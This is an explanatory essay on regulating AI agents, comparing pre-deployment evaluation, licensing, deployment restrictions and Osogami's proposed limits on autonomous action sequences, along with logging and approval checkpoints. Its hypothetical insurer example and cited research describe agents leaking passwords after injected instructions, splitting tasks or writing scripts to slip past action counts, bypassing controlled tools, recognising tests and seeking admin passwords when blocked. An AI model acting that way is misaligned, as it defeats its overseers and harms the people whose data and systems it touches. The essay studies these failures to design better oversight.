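# Comparing Regulatory Instruments for Advanced AI: Action Limits, Evaluation, Licensing and Deployment Restrictions

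## What are the four instruments, and when does each one act?

Governments have four main instruments for regulating advanced AI. They can require tests of a model before its release (pre-deployment evaluation). They can ban its release until a regulator approves it (licensing, or approval regulation). They can limit who may use a system, where, or for what (deployment restrictions). And they can limit what an AI agent, a system that acts on its own towards a goal, may do before a human has to approve the next step (action limits). Regulators have used tests, permits and recalls on medicines and aircraft for decades. Action limits are a newer proposal, which *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025) makes specifically for agents.

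### Models, agents and the people who run them

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. During training, the developer's software adjusts the weights over billions of examples until the model produces useful text, code or images. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable at a given time.

Developers turn a model into a product by combining it with other software, and the result is called an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, gives the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other parts.

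An AI agent is a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with limited human involvement. Engineers build one by surrounding a model with "scaffolding", software that gives it tools such as a memory, a web browser or control of a computer. The model plans a step, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model plans the next step. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, does not define an agent. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the Act's rules for AI systems and for general-purpose models still cover agents.

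An insurance company might use an AI agent to maintain its software. The agent can read the company's code, run commands on its machines, send email and install updates. These four permissions are its action space. When a bug report arrives, the agent reads the relevant code, runs the tests, finds that an outdated library causes the fault, installs the newer version, runs the tests again and emails the engineer on duty. A series of actions like this, with no human approval in between, is an action sequence. Each step here is routine, but the same permissions also allow the agent to email a stranger a password it finds in the code, perhaps because someone hid an instruction to do so in the bug report. They also allow it to install an update that takes down the claims system overnight.

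Such an agent involves several parties. The developer builds the model, and the deployer uses it in a product or organisation. Under *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, a developer is a "provider", a term that also covers a company that has someone else develop a system and then sells it under its own name. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a chain made up of the model provider, the system provider and the deployer. The insurer probably did not build its maintenance agent. A small software firm may have built it around a model that it paid a frontier developer to access. That firm depends for information on both the developer, which knows the model best, and the insurer, which knows its own servers best. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that a model provider cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only once the model is part of a particular agent, with particular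 tools, in a particular workplace.

### From training to daily use

Developers first collect and clean data, then use it for pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. They then refine the model for its intended uses in post-training, for instance by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. They alternate post-training with tests until they are satisfied with the results, so a good deal of testing happens long before anyone outside the company sees the model.

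Some laws set a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. The EU AI Act sets it at 10^25 floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic, and *Article 51* allows the European Commission to amend the figure as technology changes. Critics doubt that training compute is a good guide to the risks of agents.

Internal deployment comes before release and sometimes replaces it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines it as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. Systems at this stage already do real work. For example, Anthropic's chief executive had reported that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code. Employees may use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. An internal research system may also be able to change experimental code or start new training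 runs, which an outside customer's chatbot could not do.

Outsiders see almost nothing of this, because an internal product doesn't attract the user reports, press coverage and scrutiny from competitors that a public one does. They learn only what the company chooses to disclose. Kwon and Casper trace the problem to an assumption AI law took from product regulation, that risk begins when a product reaches the market. They compared three laws and one bill from the EU and the United States and found gaps in all of them. The EU's AI Act does cover some systems that are not on the market. *Article 3* counts supplying a system "for own use" as putting it into service, and *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that developers of the riskiest models must assess and reduce risks throughout the life cycle, including before a model goes on the market. It is still debatable how far the Act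 applies to a system that never leaves the company.

A developer can release a model in two main ways. It can keep the weights and sell access over the internet, which lets it cut off that access later. Or it can publish an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and change, and nobody can recall the copies.

The system keeps changing once daily use begins. Developers collect feedback and update the model, while deployers connect new tools and databases. The surroundings also matter, as Gardhouse and colleagues show with an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. The first attempt lost money, partly because the agent kept selling metal cubes below cost. Months later, a better version with a second agent acting as chief executive did much better in Anthropic's own offices. When the same system moved to the headquarters of the *Wall Street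 Journal*, it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. This is an anecdote about models from 2025, which users found easy to manipulate, but the good results in Anthropic's offices did not predict the results at the newspaper.

### Where each instrument acts

Pre-deployment evaluation takes place between training and release. Testers gather evidence about what a model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. In May 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests frontier models, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing agreements* (2026) reports that developers may hand over versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so testers can examine abilities that the safeguards would otherwise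 hide. According to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026), these agreements meant that every major US frontier developer was taking part voluntarily, and CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments. If an evaluation produced an alarming result, the government would need some other power to stop the release.

Licensing supplies that power. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving frontier models, defines approval regulation as a scheme in which a firm cannot legally market a product, or in some cases even develop it, until a regulator approves it on the basis of experiments that demonstrate its safety. The paper opens with a drug disaster that shows the difference between having evidence and having the power to decide. In 1937 the American company S.E. Massengill tested a new liquid medicine for flavour, appearance and fragrance,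 then shipped 633 crates of it. The medicine contained diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. Nobody had required the company to test for toxicity or get official approval before shipping. A 1938 law required firms to submit evidence of safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and get its approval before selling a new drug.

Licensing can apply before release. Under the scheme in *Certified Safe*, the developer of a very large model would need one authorisation before training and another before deployment. The first comes before training because someone can steal a trained model, or use it inside the company, before the developer applies to release it.

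Deployment restrictions apply from release onwards. They can confine a system to approved customers, keep it out of certain countries or forbid certain uses. They also include orders to pull a system back. EU law calls this a withdrawal if it stops a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, and a recall if it returns, disables or takes out of service a system that deployers already have. The FDA carried out the equivalent of a recall in 1937, sending nearly all its inspectors and chemists to collect the remaining 234 gallons of the medicine. With an open-weight model, inspectors would have nothing comparable to collect. Restrictions on use can also be a country's main approach to governing AI. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes how the United Kingdom told its existing regulators to govern AI at the point of use and left the development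 of frontier models alone.

Action limits work while the agent is running. In Osogami's proposal, a developer or deployer would submit a description of the action space, an autonomy limit (the longest action sequence the agent may complete before a human must step in), and evidence that shorter sequences have been safe. A regulator would then review these and decide whether to allow deployment.

That last step makes Osogami's scheme partly a licence, and such overlap is common. A licensing authority needs evaluations to make its decision, and it can attach restrictions or action limits as conditions of approval. An instrument can also span more than one stage. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) sorts ten principles for managing agents into three stages: design and development, testing and deployment, and operation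 and monitoring. It places "least privilege" (giving an agent only the access its task requires) in the design stage and human oversight in the operation stage. An action limit needs both, because someone has to decide in advance whether the maintenance agent may install updates, and a person has to be available when it reaches its limit at three in the morning.

### Before harm and after it

All four instruments are meant mainly to prevent harm. The main alternative is liability, under which a firm chooses how to act and pays if someone gets hurt and sues. A recall falls between the two, since an accident often prompts it but it is meant to prevent the next one.

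In the classic law and economics analysis, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) identified four factors that decide whether liability or regulation works better: whether the regulator or the private party knows more about the risk, whether the party could pay for all the harm it might do, whether it might escape being sued, and what each system costs to administer. For frontier AI, these factors favour different approaches. Developers know far more about their models than any regulator does, which favours liability. But an agent that disabled hospitals in several countries could do more damage than its developer could pay for, and victims might never find out whose agent had done it, both of which favour regulation. Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), showed formally that either approach can work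 better than the other and that using both is generally better than relying on one.

Writers on AI have mostly favoured prevention. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) lists the usual reasons, including that AI harms, like harms to public health, can go unnoticed and are hard to measure, so lawsuits will miss many of them. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues instead that even sophisticated rules written in advance cannot reliably anticipate harms that emerge only in real use, and that legal scholars have neglected what should happen after harm occurs. Both points seem right, and they are compatible. The insurer would like a rule that stops its agent from emailing customer records to a stranger, but its customers will still want to know who pays if that rule fails.

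### Three standards of comparison

Enforcement, the first of three standards for comparing the instruments, concerns whether anyone can see a breach and stop it. A breach of a licensing law may be a secret release or an unreported internal system, while a breach of a twelve-action limit is the agent's thirteenth action, which may take a fraction of a second and be recorded only in a log. Kwon and Casper contrast AI with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site and see monitoring data in real time. Regulators of frontier AI have mostly had to rely on what companies tell them.

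The second standard is innovation, meaning how much useful work a rule delays or deters. The months spent waiting for a decision are easy to see (FDA reviewers have 6 to 10 months for a new drug application). It is harder to count the products that small firms never start because they cannot afford the paperwork. Leaving agents unregulated can also slow their adoption. Bengio and colleagues report that uncertainty about the reliability and security of agents has become a barrier to adoption, so a test that customers trust might speed it up.

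Accountability is about who must answer for harm. If the maintenance agent wipes a database, responsibility could fall on the developer that trained the model, the software firm that gave the agent its tools, the insurer that switched it on, and perhaps the engineer who approved a request without reading it. A regulator that licensed the system may also have to answer for that decision. Bengio and colleagues conclude that none of the companies involved can make an agent safe and reliable alone. That is a sensible reason to spread duties among them, but doing so also lets each company blame the others.

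## How would limits on an agent's sequences of actions work?

Takayuki Osogami of IBM Research in Tokyo proposed in 2025 that the limit on an agent's autonomous action sequences should start at a length that experience has shown to be safe and then rise one action at a time. Much of the design reflects his main concern, existential risk, meaning human extinction or an irreversible global catastrophe. In the first of two published versions, he calls a length limit "neither a novel idea nor a sufficient solution" and asks other researchers to build on it. In the second, he argues more firmly that regulators must prohibit sequences of thousands or millions of optimised actions because nobody can be certain they are safe.

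### Why not limit computation?

Most existing thresholds use training compute, and Osogami accepts that it has been a good guide so far. Nearly all of today's language models share one basic design, the Transformer, and differ mainly in their size and the amount of text they were trained on. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which gives roughly 4 × 10^25 operations, above the EU's threshold of 10^25.

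He objects that agents gain much of their ability after training, from inference compute, the computation a model uses while it works on a task. For example, an agent can explore many lines of reasoning and keep the best. According to Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026), an ability that takes 10^26 operations of training in a model that answers in a single pass may need only 10^24, a tenth of the EU threshold, in one that samples many answers or reasons for longer. Ansari also compared the EU's rule with a US executive order, since revoked, and the UK's emerging code of practice, and found that none of them imposes any duties related to inference.

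Training thresholds still have some use. Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) notes that many ways of using extra inference compute hit a plateau, so giving a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the usual amount might waste most of it. Ansari would keep the thresholds as a first filter to find models that deserve a closer look, which seems right.

The obvious repair is to limit inference compute as well, and Osogami has four objections to that:

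- Researchers know much less about how ability grows with inference compute than with training compute. The answer depends on the search method, the task and the model.
- Several people can run the same agent in parallel without knowing about each other. Each run may be small, but the chance that one of them finds a harmful loophole grows with the number of runs.
- It is unclear where one run ends. An agent can save its results, and another agent can pick them up later.
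- Some agents keep learning. Once such an agent has found a good series of reasoning steps, it can retrain its own model to produce the whole series at once, and afterwards it needs little computation to do the same thing.

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) also warns that supervising computation in general could threaten privacy, because a government would have to learn what people are using their computers for. It doesn't need that information to notice a very large training run.

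### Why count actions?

A regulator could also try to monitor the state of the world. Safety researchers often describe an agent with a model called a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state, the agent takes an action, and the two together determine the probabilities of the next state. In this model, danger depends on both the action and the state in which the agent takes it. Installing an update is harmless on a test machine but may be ruinous on an insurer's claims server during a storm. Researchers have used this idea to build "impact measures", which penalise an agent for, say, making some states impossible to reach again.

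Osogami argues that these measures work only in fairly simple environments, such as simulated grids. An agent in the real world observes only a small part of its surroundings, and people cannot observe the rest. They also don't know which features to watch, because nobody can list everything that might cause a global catastrophe. Actions are easier to monitor because people choose the action space when they build the agent, and the agent's own software can observe every action it takes.

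So he drops the state and judges the sequence of actions alone. To make up for the missing information, he requires a sequence to be safe whatever state the world was in when it began. This is his answer to the objection that the same action can be safe in one context and dangerous in another. He concedes that the requirement may sound overly conservative. Taken literally, it would rule out installing updates, because there is always some situation in which an update would damage a server.

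Osogami's defence is that the starting state may not matter much in practice. In some systems, called ergodic, its influence fades, much as the original order of a deck of cards stops mattering after enough shuffles. But he admits that real environments generally aren't ergodic, and he cares most about the cases where they aren't. For example, if an agent deletes the only copy of a database, no later series of ordinary actions brings it back.

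### The rule

Osogami calls a sequence of actions "acceptable" if it carries low existential risk, and "strongly acceptable" if the risk is so low that every sufficiently similar sequence is also acceptable.

The simplest version of the rule measures similarity by length. Once there is enough evidence that every sequence of T-1 actions is strongly acceptable, from any starting state, agents may take T actions in a row. If they work at that length for a while and their behaviour gives no cause for concern, the regulator can treat length T as strongly acceptable and allow T+1. Osogami suggests that developers could build up this evidence together. A human intervention ends the sequence and restarts the count, so an agent that runs out of actions before finishing its task can consult a person and continue under careful supervision.

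An appendix gives the formal version. Suppose every sequence z has an unknown danger score g(z), and z is acceptable when the score is zero or less. Suppose also that the scores of two sequences never differ by more than the distance between them (g is 1-Lipschitz). If a known sequence scores -ε or lower, then any new sequence within distance ε of it scores at most -ε + ε = 0, so the new sequence is acceptable.

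A regulator must choose which sequences to treat as strongly acceptable, how to measure the distance between sequences, and how large a margin ε to use. In one of Osogami's examples, the strongly acceptable sequences are those of up to 1,000 actions, distance is the difference in length, and the margin is 1. Compute thresholds work the same way. If models trained with up to 10^24 operations have proved safe, and the margin is one power of ten, the regulator can allow 10^25.

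The compute rule's margin is a tenfold increase, while the action rule's is one more action. If each one-action increase took a month, for example, a regulator that started at 12 actions would need 988 months, or about 82 years, to reach 1,000. Osogami says he intends to slow the spread of autonomy. A regulator that wanted to move faster could choose a larger margin, but it would have to make a stronger assumption about how similar long and short sequences are.

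### Which actions count, and who counts them?

Osogami defines an action as an operation that affects the environment, such as a call to an outside program. Reasoning doesn't count, so an agent could reason for an hour before making one call and use up only one action. The revised proposal also allows a limit to count only designated actions. For the insurer's maintenance agent, a regulator might count emails and installations but not reading.

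A single action is hard to define. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, also count each call to the language model as a step, and note that whoever builds the system decides how large a step is. The maintenance agent can run a command that starts a script, and that script can perform a thousand operations. A limit of 12 actions therefore restricts the agent very little if each one can be a script. In the first version of his paper, Osogami lists what to allow as a single action among the questions that need more research.

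When several agents work together, their actions need to be counted together. Suppose the maintenance agent passes its findings to two other agents, which then work in parallel. Osogami would represent all their actions as one graph, with links from each action to those that build on it, and apply the rule to the size of the whole graph. If each of the three agents takes 12 actions, the graph has 36, even though no agent has exceeded a limit of 12. A central controller can keep the total, but agents without one would have to report their actions to each other. Agents may also build on each other's work without anyone having planned it, and Osogami says he has no solution for that case.

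To apply for approval, the small software firm behind the maintenance agent would list the agent's four permissions, propose a limit of, say, six actions, and submit its record of runs with five. The regulator's first means of enforcement is to refuse approval. Osogami also wants regulators to prohibit any agent that can cause a catastrophe with a single action, such as launching a nuclear weapon. An approved agent must still be stopped when it reaches its limit. His first version leaves open how to guarantee that, though commercial products already log agents' actions and pause some of them for approval.

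### How much evidence is enough?

The rule covers every sequence of a given length, and the number of sequences grows quickly with length. An agent with 20 possible actions has 20^5, or 3.2 million, sequences of length 5 and 64 million of length 6. At length 10 there are about 10 trillion, which would take a laboratory 28,000 years to test at a million a day. A real agent would have far more than 20 possible actions, since "send an email" alone covers every possible message to every possible recipient.

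In practice, testers would have to run the agent on many tasks and count its failures. If the chance of failure in one run is p, the chance of no failures in n independent runs is (1 - p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, the highest failure rate consistent with a record of no failures at 95% confidence. So after 30,000 runs without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 10,000. For an agent that runs a million times a day, that could mean up to 100 failures a day. To lower that bound to one a day, testers would need 3 million runs without a failure.

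A small deployer can't produce numbers like these. If the insurer's agent handles 200 bug reports a month, 30,000 runs would take it twelve and a half years. Pooling records with other insurers, as Osogami suggests for developers generally, would be much faster. But the 3/n formula assumes that the recorded runs resemble future ones, and other insurers' runs may not, because their servers are different. The formula fails entirely if a model behaves well because it has recognised a test.

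Evidence from sampled runs also doesn't match the rule, because it shows what the agent usually does, while the rule concerns what could happen in any sequence, including the strangest. Osogami makes a very similar point in another appendix, where he considers approving a new agent because its outputs are close on average to those of a trusted one. He warns that guarantees about averages may be unsuitable for events with extremely low probability and extremely high impact, and this applies equally to a record of clean runs.

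### Does safety at T-1 carry over to T?

Risk sometimes grows gradually with the number of actions. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in 1 of every 100,000 actions, independently of what came before. Over 100 actions, the chance of at least one mistake is about 0.1%. The 101st action raises it by about a thousandth of a percentage point. A regulator that accepts 100 actions has little reason to refuse 101, and would notice the risk building up long before it became large.

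The inference fails when harm requires a plan with a fixed number of steps. Suppose an agent needs six actions to destroy the insurer's records. The first five locate the records and disable the backups, and the sixth deletes the originals. Every five-action run leaves the records intact, so testers who look only for lost data will report a perfect score, however many runs they do. The regulator will then approve six-action runs, which are long enough for the plan to work.

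Careful testers might notice the disabled backups, and the formal rule depends on their doing so. A record without accidents shows at most that the danger score stayed at or below zero. To call a sequence strongly acceptable, the regulator needs to know that the score was at or below -ε. That requires evidence about near misses and warning signs, which show how close the agent came to causing harm.

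In the appendix on his assumptions, Osogami replies that N actions are safe if two assumptions hold. The first is that no single action causes a catastrophe if the agent takes it from a strongly acceptable state. The second is that a sequence of N-1 strongly acceptable actions leaves the world in such a state. But this comes close to assuming the conclusion. Once the backups are gone, one ordinary command could make the insurer lose everything, so it isn't in a strongly acceptable state, and the testers wouldn't know that from the outcome of the five actions. Osogami acknowledges that his assumptions don't hold for every action space and that only empirical studies, not theory, can support them.

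This is a serious problem for the proposal, because the agents he fears plan ahead. He describes a sophisticated sequence of actions that gradually makes the world unstable until a further action tips it over. Such an agent may also choose a different plan when it is allowed more actions, so its behaviour at T-1 may be a poor guide to its behaviour at T. The rule works best for sloppy agents, whose mistakes build up gradually.

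Raising limits slowly can still be sensible without the formal guarantee. Bengio and colleagues recommend a similar approach, "graduated autonomy", in which an agent earns more independence by proving reliable. They start from the fact that humans cannot approve every action in a long chain. An organisation that extends an agent's freedom in stages has a chance to see problems while they are small, provided someone is looking for them.

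### Short sequences and split tasks

The insurer's routine repair takes six actions, from reading the bug report to emailing the engineer. A password leak takes only three: reading the report, reading the code and emailing a stranger. Any limit on the number of actions that permits the repair also permits the leak. Kaptein and colleagues make the general point with the example of a database read followed by an external email. Each step is harmless alone, but together they may be a data breach.

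Osogami answers that designers can identify harmful actions and leave them out, and that combining a few harmless actions is still low-risk. This is plausible for human extinction but plainly wrong for a data breach, which is what the insurer's customers would be worried about. The software firm could prevent this particular leak by allowing the agent to email only the engineer on duty, but then the leak would be prevented entirely by restricting the action space, without any help from the length limit.

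Splitting a task raises another difficulty. Under a limit of 12, an agent with a 60-action job would stop four times, and each approval would restart the count. The human may see only the latest batch, in which nothing looks wrong. The formal argument is also weaker after the first batch, because Osogami defines strongly acceptable states by starting from conditions that normally occur without the agent. By then the agent has already changed the servers, so the evidence doesn't cover the next 12 actions unless the human checks what has changed as well as whether the next step looks reasonable.

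A deployer could also split the job across separate sessions, with notes saved in a file, or across several agents. The action graph is meant to deal with this, but works only if someone knows that the sessions belong together. Osogami raised the same problems against inference compute, where one run can use another's saved results and several people can run the agent in parallel. He also noted that an agent can shorten its reasoning by learning, and an agent can similarly shorten its action sequence by writing a script that does ten things at once. Kaptein and colleagues describe an agent that writes its own function for sending email and so bypasses the email tool its owner controls.

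Still, counting actions is easier to understand than counting operations, and it concerns the part of the agent's work that affects other people. But both methods require deciding where one run ends and the next begins.

### Weighing actions instead of counting them

Later proposals try to account for what the actions are. Kaptein and colleagues propose that separate software, a "policy engine", check each proposed action in light of what the agent has done so far. Each policy returns the probability that the action would break it. One of their eight example policies is a length limit, whose score rises steadily to 1 at the maximum. Another applies when the agent tries to send something outside the company, and its score depends on the most sensitive data the agent has accessed.

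The engine combines the scores into the probability that the action breaks at least one policy. Suppose the maintenance agent has a maximum of 12 actions, has taken two, and has read a file rated at 0.8 of the highest sensitivity. It now proposes to email a stranger. The length policy gives a low score of 2/12, or about 0.17, and the data policy gives 0.8. Together they give 1 - (0.83 × 0.2), or about 0.83, so the engine can block the email or call a human, whereas a length limit alone would let the leak through. The proposal is conceptual, has no experiments, and depends on someone labelling the data correctly first.

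Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes an "irreversibility budget" for military agents. Each tool call gets a score from 0 (easily undone) to 1 (permanent), and the agent must pause for a human when the total reaches a budget set by the commander. A group of agents also has a collective budget. In a hypothetical mission with eight surveillance drones, each drone has a budget of 5 and the group has a budget of 25, so the drones can't all reach their individual limits.

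The table applies three measures to the maintenance agent. The irreversibility scores are illustrative: 0 for reading and testing, 0.3 for an installation, 0.1 for an email to a colleague and 0.9 for an email to a stranger.

| What happens | All actions | Emails and installations only | Irreversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent repairs the fault and emails the engineer | 6 | 2 | 0.4 |
| The agent reads a password and emails it to a stranger | 3 | 1 | 0.9 |
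| The agent reads the report and code, runs the tests and installs a faulty update | 4 | 1 | 0.3 |

With a budget of 0.5, the repair goes ahead and the leak triggers a pause. Sahoo's total includes the action the agent has just taken, so the pause could come after the email has been sent, too late to prevent the leak. Sahoo also requires agents to present their planned actions with a projected total, which would let a human step in beforehand. The faulty update passes on all three measures. It takes fewer actions than the good repair and is no harder to undo. Its only fault is that it doesn't work, and the insurer needs a test server to find that out.

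### Measuring autonomy and agency directly

Other researchers would regulate a property of the agent itself, its autonomy, but they have not agreed on how to measure it. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that the field lacks a standard scale of autonomy, and warn that without one, governments may apply the same rules to very different agents. They adapt the scale that engineers use for self-driving cars. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose five levels based on how far the agent acts without its user. They stress that developers choose how much autonomy an agent has, and can use a very capable model to build an agent that asks permission for everything.

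*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) separates two choices, autonomy and agency, that an autonomy scale can conflate. Autonomy is how much human involvement the agent needs, and agency depends on what the agent can reach and do. Law and company policy can set hard limits on autonomy by reserving some decisions for people, and on agency by closing off some data and systems. The maintenance agent's password leak is mainly a problem of agency, which is another reason a limit on autonomy doesn't prevent it.

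Levels are easier to write into a rule than a full record of actions, but they are coarse. *MI9* (2025), a framework for supervising agents while they run, scores planning from 0 to 3. An agent gets 1 if its plans have two or three steps with fixed logic, and 2 if they have four or more steps with branches. An agent that makes branching plans of 4 steps can therefore get the same score as one that makes branching plans of 4,000, although this difference is what concerns Osogami.

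According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, which measure how well an agent performs, not how far it acts without its user. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) instead read the code that connects the model to its tools, without running the agent. They score the code for the impact the agent could have and the oversight it is under. This method is cheaper and safer than a live trial. A regulator could use it to check the action space in an application, but not to predict which of the permitted actions the model will choose.

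The most ambitious proposal would measure and adjust agency inside the model. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) divides agency into three parts. Preference rigidity is how firmly a system sticks to the same preferences across tasks. Independent operation is how far it proceeds without asking. Goal persistence is how hard it keeps trying when something blocks it. If the library fails to install, an agent with low persistence reports the problem to the engineer, while one with high persistence might look for an administrator's password.

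They would find these traits with linear probes, simple statistical tools that look for a direction in a model's internal activity corresponding to a trait such as persistence. Software can then push the activity along or against that direction until the probe's reading reaches a chosen value between -1 and 1. Regulators could require tests at standard levels of agency, set stricter limits for sensitive fields such as critical infrastructure, and ban systems above a fixed level. Insurers could charge more for systems with higher readings.

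In principle this addresses a weakness of every behavioural record, since a deceptive agent can behave well while someone is watching. Boddy and Joseph argue that its internal activity would be harder to fake. But the earlier work they build on, by Chen and colleagues, controlled a model's picture of its user, such as the user's age or education, and controlling how stubbornly an agent pursues a goal is a large step beyond that. Boddy and Joseph say that their approach needs empirical validation and that their three dimensions are a starting point that may not be sufficient. A regulator would also need access to the model's internals, which the small software firm doesn't have if it only pays a frontier developer to use the model.

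Singapore's approach is less exact. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a release from the country's Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), describes guidance under which organisations should limit their agents' autonomy and access to tools and data, and define "significant checkpoints" that require human approval. An organisation that follows it can place a checkpoint just before a dangerous action, however many actions the agent has already taken. For the insurer, this would be just before an update reaches the claims server.

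## Can the length and content of an agent's actions be limited in practice?

A checkpoint in front of the claims server works only if the insurer's software can recognise an update before it happens, pause the agent and reach someone able to judge the update. Most of the parts already exist for a single agent inside one company. They work less well when the agent runs for hours, and worse when several agents share their work.

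### Counting actions and keeping records

The obvious unit to count is the tool call, a single request from the model to outside software, such as to run a command. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses this unit for a sample of 998,481 calls from customers' agents. Software can count tool calls without interpreting them, which makes them convenient for a legal rule. But a single call can run a whole script, so a regulator would need to define what counts as one action for each tool. It could, for instance, count a script that installs four libraries as four installations.

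Sequences of actions are harder to observe than single calls. Anthropic sees the tool calls its model makes for outside customers, but it has no reliable way to link them into sessions, so it had to analyse each call in isolation. It can follow a whole session only in its own programming agent, Claude Code. A frontier developer in the same position couldn't tell how many actions the maintenance agent had already taken. The small software firm or the insurer would have to count them, and the regulator would have to rely on their records.

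*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) assesses three ways to give outsiders a better view of what agents do: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. An identifier shows that an AI agent is involved in an interaction, and which one. It covers everything the agent does, including its use of outside tools, whereas a watermark covers only text, images or audio. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) adds that the identifier should indicate which developer is accountable. A stranger who received an email from the maintenance agent would then know whom to contact. A regulator could also use identifiers to add up one agent's actions across several sessions, which is necessary to enforce a limit on sequences of actions.

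Logs are easy to produce, and *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that engineers can design agents to record their own activity in detail, which makes their actions in some ways easier to trace than a human employee's. The same paper warns that agents work too fast and at too large a scale for traditional monitoring. An agent that acts every five seconds produces 17,280 entries a day. Nobody at the insurer will read that many, so software has to pick out the few that need attention.

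A log is also poor evidence if the company that keeps it can rewrite it after an accident. The standard remedy is a hash chain, in which each log entry contains a short code computed from the entry before it. Changing even one letter of an old entry changes its code, which then no longer matches the code stored in the next entry. The insurer could send the newest code to an outside body every hour so that the body could detect any later rewriting. The chain can't show that an entry was accurate when it was written, so separate software, not the agent, should write the log.

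Detailed logs can compromise privacy, because the maintenance agent's log would contain customer records and staff emails. Chan and colleagues describe versions of each measure that differ in how much data they collect and how informative the data is. The time, the tool, the recipient's domain and the approver's name would often be enough for a regulator to check a limit without the full text of every email.

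### Where to put the approval points

Many agents already run with restricted permissions or approval requirements. Anthropic estimates that 80% of the tool calls in its sample came from agents with at least one such safeguard, and that 73% had a human involved in some way. It used its model Claude to classify each call from its context. Anthropic's manual checks found that Claude sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when they had none, so the true figures are probably lower. Anthropic also couldn't tell whether a call was part of real work or a test.

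In the same sample, only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A limit of 12 actions would stop an agent about 83 times in every 1,000 actions. If the agent resembled the average in Anthropic's sample, a rule requiring approval before each irreversible action would stop it about 8 times. The reviewer would have about a tenth as much work and would see the irreversible actions.

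The insurer would still need a few more checkpoints, because a faulty update to the claims server is harmful even though it is reversible. The software firm could set permissions for each tool. The agent may read code and run tests freely, email only the engineer on duty, and install updates on a test machine, but it must ask before installing anything on the claims server. These rules are easy to explain and to check in a log, and they would also stop the password leak.

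### How long agents now work alone

Anthropic measured "turns" in Claude Code, which last from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months, but the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled by mid-February and people came back from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

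The rise was smooth across Anthropic's model releases, so better models can't be the whole explanation. Users were also giving the agent more freedom and harder jobs. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic concludes that its models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them. The figures cover one company's product, used mostly for programming. They are also almost a year old, and the longest turns are probably longer today.

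People often confuse these durations with the "time horizons" published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a 50% horizon of two hours means an agent is expected to succeed half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, and the agent usually finishes them several times faster than the expert.

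By May 2026 the best models were too capable for METR's tasks, and METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. The full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of such tasks doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

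Agents are much less dependable than those figures suggest. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports METR's estimates for early 2026, which put the time horizon of the best public models at about 12 hours for 50% success but only about an hour and a half for 80%. Even 80% is far below what an insurer would want from software with access to its claims server. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring it accurately would take many more tasks.

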